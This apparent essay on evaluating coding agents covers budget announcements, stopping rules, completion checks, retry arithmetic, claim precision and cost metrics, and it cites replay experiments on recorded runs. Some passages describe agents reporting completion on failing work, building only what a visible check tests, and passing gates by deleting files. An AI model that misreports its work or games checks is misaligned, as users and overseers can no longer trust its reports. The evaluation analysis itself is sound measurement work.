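|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short Python functions | Repository issues | Repository issues |
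| Main model | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GPT-5.4 |
| Budget | 1,532 tokens | 50 tool calls | 50,000 tokens |
| What the agent sees | One sentence, or a countdown | Counter and advice | Counter and warning |
| Neutral text for comparison | Yes | No | None described |
| Effect on success | −2.8 points | +18.6 points | No meaningful change |

Part of Budget Tracker's gain probably came from agents submitting in time. In the version of mini-swe-agent that *Notes on mini-swe-agent* describes, a run that reaches its limit returns only a status and a message, so a working patch may get no credit if the agent hasn't submitted it.

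The average number of tool calls indicates how often this could have mattered. Without the tracker, raising the limit from 50 to 60 calls increased the average from 46.0 to 50.7. If the agent behaved the same way under both hidden limits, the 4.7 extra calls out of a possible 10 mean that, on average, about 47% of runs were still active between the two limits, so roughly half the runs hit the 50-call limit. The higher limit raised the success rate by 16.4 points, slightly less than adding the tracker did at the 50-call limit.

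*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Its researchers gave mini-swe-agent a count of the commands it had used, because agents without the count tended to use up their whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

If this is right, the benefit of telling an agent its limit will depend on how runs that exceed the limit are scored. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts every such run as unresolved, so an agent could gain a lot from knowing when to submit. *SWE-Serve* (2026) still tests the patch from such a run, so knowing the limit should matter less.

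Submitting in time can't be the whole explanation, because Ramp's agents also had a reason to submit and apparently didn't respond to it. The budget's unit may matter, since an agent that issues one command at a time can count its remaining tool calls exactly but can't easily predict how many tokens its next step will use. Nabi and colleagues suggest that announcing a budget may work better when the agent can count it, though they haven't tested this.

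Budget Tracker's advice may also help by itself. Liu and colleagues tested the tracker on retail tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation. The ordinary agent averaged 6.6 tool calls and did equally well with limits of 30 and 50, so a limit of 50 made no practical difference. Adding the tracker at that limit still raised the success rate from 59.0% to 63.2%. The agent wasn't running out of calls, so the gain could come from the advice or the mere presence of extra text. With only 114 tasks, it could also be chance.

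Models may also differ in how they respond to a budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows some of its models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, a running token countdown without enforcing the budget. Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. The page contains no experiment, but it suggests that at least some current models respond to a token budget.

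A more capable model won't necessarily make better use of information about its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate how much more budget they needed, and found that general ability correlated only weakly with budget awareness (about 0.35). Training improved the agents' warnings that they were unlikely to finish. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within a stated budget. Its prompt requires the agent to state how many tokens each step will use, then gives the actual number.

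To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run one model on repository-scale tasks, separately under a token limit and a tool-call limit. Under each limit, they would compare no added text, neutral text, a plain counter, and a counter with advice, and score the unfinished patches as well as the submitted ones. None of the three experiments does this, and none reports whether announcing the budget changes the number of false completions.

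### Reporting what the agent knew

An evaluator who publishes a budget curve should state whether the agent knew its limit, because readers can't always tell from the recorded messages. For example, Anthropic's servers insert the countdown into what the model sees but don't include the remaining budget in the responses they return to the developer.

The exact wording of the budget message, any advice it includes, when the agent saw it and what the budget counts also matter. Anthropic's countdown counts each piece of text once, whereas Nabi and colleagues counted the whole conversation again at every call. In the earlier example of a 50-call run, their method would count about 25 times as many tokens as Anthropic's.

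The evaluator should also say whether each point on the curve came from separate runs. Announced limits need separate runs, because the announcement may change the agent's behaviour. For hidden limits, the evaluator can calculate every point from one set of long runs, which removes a source of noise. In the silent condition, Nabi and colleagues' agents resolved 57.4% of runs at the tight cap but only 53.5% at the medium cap. The larger cap can't have made the agents worse, since they didn't know about either cap, so the drop is probably due to chance. If the researchers had calculated the tight-cap rate from the medium-cap runs, it could not have been higher than 53.5%.

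## Stopping rules and completion checks

An agent can end its run too early, when more effort would have fixed the work, or too late, when the work already passes. Stopping late wastes money and gives the agent time to break what it has built. Agent A ended 38 runs by choice with failing work. In 5 of its failing runs, the work had passed earlier and the agent then broke it.

Different tools address the two errors. A stopping rule ends a run as soon as some visible condition holds, so it can only make the agent stop sooner. A completion check can reject the agent's claim to be finished. If the harness then sends the agent back to work, the check can also correct early stopping.

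### Replaying recorded runs

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping rules on about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. All eight models ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, also ran in SWE-agent.

To replay a run, the researchers start from the original repository, execute the recorded commands in order without calling the model, and save the patch after each command. In newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. They then run the hidden tests on every distinct patch and count the tokens the agent had used up to that point. The results show when the patch first passed, whether a later edit broke it, and how many tokens the agent used afterwards.

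To evaluate a stopping rule, they look up the patch and the cost at the moment when the rule would have ended the run. This requires no new runs if three conditions hold:

- The record contains everything that the rule and the evaluator use.
- The rule decides only from what the agent has already seen.
- The rule doesn't affect the agent or its environment before it ends the run.

Under these conditions, as with a hidden budget, the agent would have issued the same commands up to the stopping point with or without the rule. Changing the prompt, asking the agent a question or training it further could change those commands, so testing any of these requires new runs.

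Replayed or saved patches matched the recorded final patch in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. This is reassuring about the patches at the end of runs, but it doesn't verify every earlier patch.

Replay also makes the comparison much more precise. The stopped run and the full run are identical up to the stopping point, so their results can differ only if the agent later changed the patch. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks with replay and 1,184 with separate runs, which is more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

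### Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

The repository's tests passed during 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent. The model then issued another 18 commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, depending on the tasks, it submitted the same patch it had when the tests passed.

The simplest rule submits the patch at the first passing test. A more cautious one waits until the tests have passed twice on the same patch. The second pass may add little evidence about the code, but it suggests that the agent has finished editing. The cautious rule had these effects on runs that the researchers hadn't used to design it:

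| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | Change in cost | Change in success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| New tasks from two familiar repositories | −23.1% | −1.7 points |
| Tasks from seven new repositories | −17.6% | −1.3 points |
| Replication with 386 new runs | −22.8% | −1.0 points |

The saving is well supported, but the researchers couldn't rule out a meaningful loss of quality. They had decided in advance to call the rule "non-inferior" only if the 95% interval for the change in success excluded a loss of more than 2 points. In the replication, the estimated change was only −1.0 points, but the interval included losses of more than 2. They recorded these criteria in a dated internal log, not a public registry.

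The verdict also depended on what counted as the patch. The original scoring missed edits that the agent had staged for commit in Git. Under that scoring, the replication showed no loss and passed the test. A partial correction to the scoring produced the 1-point loss, which made the replication fail the test.

### Where the lost successes come from

Yang and colleagues break down a rule's effect on the success rate as

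ΔQ = −r · u · δ

- ΔQ is the change in the success rate compared with letting every run finish.
- r is the share of runs that the rule stops.
- u is the share of those stopped runs in which the agent, left alone, would have ended with a different patch.
- δ is the net repair per changed run: the share of these changes that turn a failing patch into a passing one, minus the share that do the opposite.

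For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the two-pass rule has r = 0.88, u = 0.40 and δ = 0.08, so

ΔQ = −0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = −0.028

or a loss of 2.8 percentage points. There were 386 runs. The rule stopped about 340 of them, and in about 136 of those the agent went on to change its patch. The changes repaired about 11 more patches than they broke, and 11 out of 386 is 2.8%.

Stopping at the first pass would have lost more successes, a net 21 (5.4 points). Between that point and the end of the run, 24 failing patches became passing ones and 3 passing patches began to fail.

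In mini-SWE-agent, the same model lost only 0.3 points under the two-pass rule, although δ was almost the same at 0.07. The rule stopped a smaller share of runs, and the agent changed its patch in 10% of those. So later edits were about as useful in both harnesses, but SWE-agent produced many more of them.

An evaluator can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires hidden tests, and using another model's value is risky. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, meaning that its later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping after two passes would have raised its success rate by 0.9 points. This evidence is thin because the figures correspond to a later change in about 11 of the 229 runs and a net loss of 2 working patches.

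The rule has almost no effect on models whose runs rarely include a pass of the repository's tests. For Qwen3-Coder, two Gemma models and GLM-4.7-Flash, those tests passed in at most 6% of runs. Some of these models checked their work with scripts of their own, which the rule didn't count as tests.

### How long to wait

In about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed, the patch failed the hidden tests, because self-written tests often reflect the agent's own misreading of the task. Qwen3.6-27B's patches failed the hidden tests 28% of the time even when it ran the test file or module where those tests belong.

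Most of those patches would have failed anyway. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a failing patch at that moment, but only 2% to 6% later reached a passing one. A stopping rule therefore loses few successes on these runs, but it doesn't prevent the user from receiving a broken patch with passing tests.

How many passes to wait for depends on what a solved task is worth. If C is the average cost per run and Q the success rate, waiting for pass j + 1 instead of stopping at pass j pays when a solved task is worth more than

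(C at pass j + 1 − C at pass j) / (Q at pass j + 1 − Q at pass j)

In SWE-agent, each extra solved task took between 0.8 and 8.4 million tokens, priced as ordinary input. Waiting for four passes still saved 32% to 35% of the cost and lost at most 0.6 points, while waiting for two saved 54.2% and lost 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the extra passes were rarely worth their cost.

Much larger savings are possible with hindsight. A rule that had access to the hidden results and could stop at any command would have cut Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent by 75% without losing any successes. Abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed accounts for 36 of those 75 percentage points. The agent isn't told which runs those are, and counting passing tests doesn't identify them.

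### Telling, asking and training the agent

In new runs where the agent was told to submit once its tests passed, instead of being stopped by an outside rule, the cost fell by only 8.4%.

Asking the model whether to submit worked even less well. The researchers asked Qwen3.6-27B this at its first passing test, and it answered yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to keep working, the hidden tests would already have accepted its patch 61% to 72% of the time. The researchers also had a fresh copy of the model judge the work from the issue, the patch and the test output. This saved 14.0%, compared with 20.8% for the two-pass rule on the same runs.

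Training was more effective. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own runs, cut off once the tests had passed twice. Over six repetitions of the training, the new agent saved 30.0% without any outside rule, and success fell by an average of 1.2 points. The change in individual repetitions ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points, so again the researchers couldn't establish that quality was maintained. The choice of stopping point mattered a great deal, since a model trained to stop at random points solved only 2.2% of its tasks.

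All eight models were open, and four came from the Qwen family. The researchers turned off extended thinking where the model allowed it. Commercial frontier agents may behave differently. The agents in *Multi-step SWE* mostly stopped too early, and a rule that only ends runs sooner can't fix that.

### A check that can reject the claim

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Chen tested a completion check on simulated retail customer service tasks from tau2-bench, not on coding tasks. After each conversation, the same model that served the customer reviewed up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could mark the work incomplete. It had no access to the database that the benchmark uses to score the result.

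Six models produced 229 episodes. The study counts an episode as claimed complete if the agent or the customer ended the conversation, which is a rougher measure than an explicit report of completion.

| | Correct | Invalid | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | 92 | 131 | 41% |
| Claims the check rejected | 16 | 83 | 16% |
| Claims the check accepted | 76 | 48 | 61% |

Another 6 invalid episodes ended without a claim. If they count as accepted, because the check didn't reject them, the check raised the share of correct results from 40% to 58%.

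The check improved claim precision but not the work itself, because it ran after the benchmark had settled the score and the agent got no second try. The number of correct results that reached the user fell from 92 to 76. The check also couldn't undo the agent's actions, so a wrongly issued refund would stand even after a rejection.

If the user discards everything the check rejects, they avoid 83 bad results but lose 16 good ones. The check is then worth using if accepting a bad result does more than about a fifth as much harm as a good result does good (16/83), ignoring the running cost of less than a cent per episode. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the check's value, but they still count the 16 rejected good results as successes. They acknowledge that withholding good work has a downside they didn't measure.

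The pooled figures also hide large differences between models. The rates published for each model imply that the check caught 25 of 28 invalid claims by Qwen Turbo, which succeeded in 12% of its episodes, but only 2 of 16 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which succeeded in 62.5%. Each model reviewed its own work, so the difference could come from the reviewer's skill or from how convincing the mistakes were. Qwen Turbo may also have rejected almost everything, which can't be ruled out because the study doesn't report how many correct results each model rejected. Whatever the cause, the pooled rate greatly overstates the protection the check gives with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

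In a small pilot on airline tasks, the check again caught 61% of the invalid results (25 of 41), but it rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones.

### Retrying until the check accepts

A harness can respond to a rejection by starting a new attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces correct work, t the chance that the check accepts correct work, and f the chance that it accepts incorrect work. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

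- The check accepts correct work, with probability pt.
- The check accepts incorrect work, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The check rejects the work, and the harness tries again.

If the attempts are independent and p, t and f stay the same, every attempt has the same ratio of good to bad acceptances. So whenever the harness finally accepts something, the probability that it is correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

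The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so retrying produces more results but doesn't make them more reliable. The same was true when the user relied on Agent A's reports alone.

With p = 20%, t = 1 and f = 10%, the formula gives 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08), or 71%.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and correct | Accepted and incorrect | Nothing accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
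| 3 | 44.8% | 17.9% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

To reach 95% with this agent, the check could accept no more than about 1.3% of incorrect work. With a better agent (p = 60%), the original check, with its 10% error rate, would reach 94%.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent has a 40% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is still 20%, and after one attempt 71% of accepted results are correct. With unlimited retries, the check eventually accepts a result on every task. The accepted results are correct on 87% of the solvable tasks and none of the impossible ones, so the overall share of correct results falls to 43%. With a limit of ten attempts, an impossible task still has a 65% chance of a false accept (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

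Real coding tasks look more like this second case. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B solved about two-thirds of its tasks overall, but when it failed a task on the first run, a second independent run succeeded only 16% of the time.

The attempts also stop being independent if the agent learns why the check rejected its work. That feedback can raise p, which is the main reason to give it. It can raise f as well, because agents sometimes build only what the visible check tests.

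### Taking the decision away from the agent

Many harnesses end the run when the agent declares itself finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a design in which that declaration has no effect. The design has a worker (the agent), a gate (the completion check) and a budget that includes a maximum number of attempts. The worker can't edit the gate or its reference data, and the gate checks the files without reading the worker's account of them.

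On each attempt, the worker edits the files and the harness confirms that the worker hasn't touched the protected ones. The gate then passes or rejects the work, and the harness writes the result to a permanent log. A pass ends the loop as "done", and a rejection leads to another attempt until the budget runs out or the work stops progressing. If the gate can't run at all, the loop ends with an error, because the worker can't fix that by trying again.

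Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the loop ends within the maximum number of attempts if every call to the worker and the gate ends. They also prove that the loop never reports "done" without a recorded pass from the gate. This follows from the procedure, since only a pass leads to "done" and no step uses the worker's claim to be finished.

Projects with several steps are harder to bound, because a failure in a late step may reopen an earlier, finished step for repair and restore its attempts. If each step had its own repair limit and reopening the step also restored that limit, two steps could reopen each other forever. The design therefore sets one limit, R, on repair rounds for the whole project, so the total number of attempts can't exceed R + 1 times the sum of the steps' attempt limits. With five steps, three attempts per step and two repair rounds, the project can use at most (2 +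 1) × (5 × 3) = 45 attempts.

These proofs establish that a gate passed the work, but the gate may still be wrong. The paper shows how hard it is to measure the false-accept rate f. The researchers damaged sound work in 209 ways, using the same collection of faults they had already used to repair their gates. The gates accepted none of it, which puts f at no more than about 1.8%. But when the researchers froze the gates and introduced a new family of faults, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

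For the agent with p = 20% and t = 1, at least 93% of accepted results would be correct at the first error rate, and 52% at the second. These figures may not apply to an actual agent, because its mistakes may differ from deliberate damage.

The researchers found 47 gates in their own catalogue that passed when whatever they were supposed to check was missing, so a worker could pass by deleting the file. Another error made the measurements look better than they were. When a worker's file was empty or malformed, some gates reported that they couldn't run instead of rejecting it. This removed 84 of 233 damaged samples from the calculation, and the error rate on the rest looked perfect.

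Adding a second check can lower claim precision. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a language model must also approve whatever passes the gate, the combination can't accept more bad work than the gate alone. But it can reject more good work. In the earlier example, if the model lowers f from 10% to 8% and t from 100% to 60%, the share of accepted results that are correct drops from 71% to 65%.

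### Whose score it is

A score obtained with a completion check measures the agent and the check together. Suppose Agent A's harness adds a check with the same error rates as the one in the retail experiment, which accepted 83% of correct claims and 37% of invalid ones. The check would accept about 33 of Agent A's 40 correct claims and about 11 of its 30 false completions. Claim precision would rise from 57% to 75%, and the declared-and-verified rate would fall from 40% to 33% if only accepted claims count, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

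The effect is largest when the harness uses the scoring oracle as the check, because f is then zero by that oracle's standard. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would score 89% after ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That score is the agent's pass@10, and it includes the oracle's help. With the separate check from the table, the same agent would deliver correct work on 69% of tasks and incorrect work on 28%.

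Zhang and colleagues report a measure they call "Pass@Budget", which differs from all three versions defined earlier. They take only the runs that used at most 84,388 tokens, the median for their retail data, and calculate the share that the oracle passed. With the basic harness, leaving out the longer runs raises the pass rate from 37.9% to 47.2%. With the completion check, the pass rate among the shorter runs is 50.9%. That includes any correct work that the check rejected, so it doesn't show how often a user would have received a correct result within the budget.

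## Choosing and reporting the metrics

The choice of rate for a coding agent should start from the decision it has to support, because no single rate suits every use.

| Decision | Figures to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | Oracle-verified success, with the same harness, tasks, budget and cutoff rule | It doesn't depend on how readily each model claims success |
| Buy an agent whose work someone will review | Oracle-verified success if the reviewer checks everything, or claim rate and claim precision if the reviewer checks only claimed work | The reviewer catches false completions, but each one takes up review time |
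| Run an agent without review | Declared-and-verified rate, and false completions as a share of runs | The user receives both the good and the bad results |
| Estimate the most a model could do | Ever-passed rate or success with oracle feedback, at a large budget and over several attempts | Another harness could stop the model at a better moment or make it continue |

These figures can differ widely for the same agent. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single run. They estimate that at least one of five runs would pass on 52.9% of the tasks, and that all five would pass on only 15.5%. The 52.9% figure is suitable for estimating the most the model could do, but 15.5% is more relevant to a user who needs the same job done correctly every time.

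### Agents A and B

Suppose a user is choosing between Agent A and Agent B (not the Agent B in the earlier example). Each makes 100 runs with a budget of $10 per run.

| How the run ends | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent reports completion | 40 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Agent reports that it could not finish | 2 | 8 | 2 | 37 |
| Budget runs out | 5 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
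| All runs | 47 | 53 | 43 | 57 |

Agent A leads on oracle-verified success, 47% to 43%. Agent B leads on claim precision, 83% (38/46) to 57% (40/70).

Without review, the user accepts every report of completion. Let V be the value of a correct claimed result and L the loss from a false completion. If all other outcomes are worth nothing and the agents cost the same, 100 runs are worth

Agent A: 40V − 30L

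Agent B: 38V − 8L

Agent B is better when

38V − 8L > 40V − 30L

22L > 2V

L > V/11

If a correct result does V good and a false completion does L harm, Agent B is the better choice unless L is less than V/11. When L equals V, 100 runs of Agent A are worth 10V and 100 runs of Agent B are worth 30V. Agent A does more harm than good once L exceeds 1.33V, and Agent B does once L exceeds 4.75V. Above 4.75V, the user shouldn't run either agent without review.

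The comparison changes if a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks each claimed result at a cost of R. Agent A is then worth 40V − 70R and Agent B is worth 38V − 46R, so Agent B is better only if R exceeds V/12. If the reviewer instead checks the work from all 100 runs, whatever the agent reported, review costs the same for both and Agent A is better by 4V.

### Raising claim precision by claiming less

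An agent that claims success once in 100 runs, and is right, has a claim precision of 100%. If it never claims success, its precision is undefined.

The claim rate has the opposite weakness, since an agent can reach 100% by always claiming success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an analysis of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but resolved only 44% of its tasks. If each submission counts as a claim, that model has a claim rate of 100% and a precision of 44%.

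Evaluators should therefore report both. Multiplying them gives the declared-and-verified rate:

Agent A: 70% × 57% = 40%

Agent B: 46% × 83% = 38%

An agent can't raise this product by withholding correct claims or by adding false ones, but false claims don't lower it either.

It also helps to check how often an agent reports failure on work that the oracle passes. Agent B reported failure in 39 runs, and the oracle passed its work in only 2 of them, so its high precision doesn't come from reporting much good work as failed.

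### Cost per verified success

Cost per verified success is the amount spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number that pass the oracle. If Agent A's 100 runs cost $423 and 47 pass, each success costs $9.00 on average. If the agent declared itself finished in only 40 of those 47, a user who accepts only correct declarations pays $10.58 for each.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, does the same calculation with tokens and includes failed runs because whoever deploys the agent has to pay for them. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates cost only over runs that completed the task and reports the cost of failed runs separately, because an average over both describes neither. In its experiment, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

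With a gap that large, the choice of convention matters. If half of an agent's runs succeed at $1 each and the other half fail at $2.20 each, the average successful run costs $1, but the user spends $3.20 per success.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a related measure for a single problem:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

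If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer. Cost-of-pass is therefore the expected cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds, and it is infinite if the model can never solve the problem.

Averaging cost-of-pass over problems gives a different figure from the cost per verified success. Suppose an agent spends $1 per attempt and has a 90% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another. Running each task once costs $2 and produces one success on average, so the cost per verified success is $2. The cost-of-pass is $1.11 for the first task and $10 for the second, an average of $5.56. This average is the expected cost per task of retrying until both are solved, assuming there is a reliable way to recognise a correct attempt.

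To avoid infinite costs, Erol and colleagues also let a human expert solve any problem where the expert would be cheaper than the model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the expected cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B available and $2.03 with o3-mini, which costs more per token but solves more of the problems. On two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B was the cheapest of the ten models they tested.

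Without a charge of this kind for unsolved tasks, an agent that gives up early can look very good. Suppose an agent solves the 10 easiest of 100 tasks for $1 each and gives up on the other 90 after spending $0.20 on each. It spends $28 in total, or $2.80 per verified success, which is less than a third of Agent A's cost even though it leaves 90 tasks unsolved.

If a person then finishes every failed task for h dollars, the totals are

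Cheap agent: 28 + 90h

Agent A: 423 + 53h

Agent A is cheaper overall when h exceeds $10.68, which is a very low price for a programming task. This calculation assumes someone can identify the failures.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, provide a real example from 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Harness and model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
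|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.67% | $0.520 | $0.679 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.33% | $0.554 | $0.745 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 72.67% | $0.365 | $0.502 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.67% | $0.102 | $0.156 |

The configuration with the lowest success rate has by far the lowest cost per success. Claude Code solved 33 more tasks than the Qwen configuration and spent about $125 more, or $3.80 for each additional success. Many companies would pay that to save a developer's time, but they couldn't see that option from the last column alone.

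*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that cost per successful task is the right final measure of efficiency, but it proposes minimising cost only as long as success doesn't fall by more than an agreed margin. This rules out savings that come from giving up on tasks.

### How much the figures could change by chance

If Agent A's 100 runs cover 100 different tasks, its success rate of 47% has a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 57% (using the Wilson formula). If the 100 runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, they contain less information, because an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again.

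For k runs per task, the interval is wider by a factor of about

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs at the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.75, which is within the range that Srinivasan and colleagues found for coding agents, the interval is twice as wide, so the 100 runs are about as informative as single runs at 25 different tasks.

The usual solution is to resample tasks instead of runs. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work where a pilot gave a correlation of 0.48, describes the procedure:

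1. Average the results of all the runs at each task.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the benchmark.
3. Average the task results in the sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

*Multi-step SWE* also calculates its intervals over tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts, with an interval of 11.6% to 25.7%. Treating its four attempts at each of the 69 tasks as 276 independent results would give about 14% to 23%, which is much too narrow.

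Running each task more times makes the average score more precise, but adding new tasks usually helps more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Going from one run per task to two cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of extra runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks instead would halve the variance. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, ran each configuration five times on each of 15 tasks. Two of their models scored 80.0% and 81.3%, a difference of one success in 75 attempts.

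Evaluators sometimes try to reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied between runs at temperature zero, and that DeepSWE-preview's success rate in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

Comparing agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise, since a hard task tends to lower both scores. Suppose Agent A leads Agent B by 4 points on oracle-verified success. If each attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±14 points. Now suppose they attempted the same 100 tasks. Both passed 37, A alone passed 10, B alone passed 6 and neither passed 47. The interval shrinks to about ±8 points, though a 4-point lead could still easily be chance.

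Even a paired comparison can miss variation between runs made at different times. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) repeated an unchanged customer-service test three days later. The average didn't change, but the interval for the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points, so the study treats differences of a few points on that test as ordinary variation.

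Claim precision needs its own interval because agents make different numbers of claims. Agent A's precision is 57% over 70 claims, with an interval of 45% to 68%, and Agent B's is 83% over 46 claims, with an interval of 69% to 91%. With several runs per task, the evaluator should resample the tasks and recount both the claims and the correct claims in each resample, because the number of claims also varies.

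The evidence that B's claims are more reliable is thus much stronger than the evidence that A solves more tasks. The V/11 threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on A's lead of just two correct claims. If A's true lead were 10 correct claims per 100 runs, with the same gap in false completions, the threshold would be 10V/22, or about 0.45V. If A had no lead, B would be better at any positive L.

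Leaderboards often rank agents by differences that are too small to support a ranking. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares the top ten agents on each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and finds no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs on either leaderboard. The SWE-bench agents were all within 3.6 points of each other, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Dong and colleagues recommend grouping such agents into tiers.

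Cost can separate agents whose success rates are tied. Four of the tied Terminal-Bench agents had median costs ranging from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. But cost per success is noisier than cost alone, because chance affects the number of successes. In one of Hu and colleagues' configurations, cost per success varied more than three times as much as cost between repeated evaluations.

### A reporting list, filled in for Agent A

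The example assumes one run at each of 100 tasks.

| What to report | Agent A |
|---|---|
| Model, harness and settings | Agent A, with the version of each |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, one run each, no harness failures |
| Oracle | Hidden tests, error rates not measured |
| Completion check during the run | None |
| Budget | $10 per run, not announced to the agent, with prices and token counts published |
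| Treatment of work at the cutoff | Oracle tests the existing edits |
| Oracle-verified success | 47% (38% to 57%) |
| Claim rate | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Claim precision | 57% (45% to 68%) |
| Declared-and-verified rate | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| Exits | 40 correct claims, 30 false completions, 10 reports of failure (2 pass), 20 cut off (5 pass) |
| Total spending | $423 |
| Cost per verified success | $9.00 |
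| Result, report and cost of each run | Published, so that others can make paired comparisons |

Current leaderboards cover some of this list well. Version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index, introduced in November 2026, has 322 tasks across three benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes three attempts per task, averaged so that each task has equal weight. The company lists different settings of an agent separately and publishes the cost, tokens and time per task. It also reports how often models refuse tasks on safety grounds and how often an otherwise passing attempt scores zero for cheating. An attempt that exceeds the time limit scores zero, even if the unfinished work would pass.

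A reader can estimate the cost per verified success on Terminal-Bench 4.1, one of the three benchmarks in the combined index, by dividing the cost per task by the pass rate. This doesn't work for the index as a whole because the average score on another of its benchmarks, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, isn't a pass rate. That benchmark gives 70% to 100% credit to attempts that pass all the essential checks. The published costs use current estimates of how much text providers can reuse from a cache, so they may differ from what the original runs cost.

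Artificial Analysis doesn't list confidence intervals or agents' claims of completion among its measures. Its figures are useful for comparing overall performance and cost, but not for determining how often an agent will report success on work that fails. Its public results page, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, warns that a higher index score doesn't make an agent the best choice for every workflow. The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, with changes to its tasks and grading, so anyone quoting a score should give the version.
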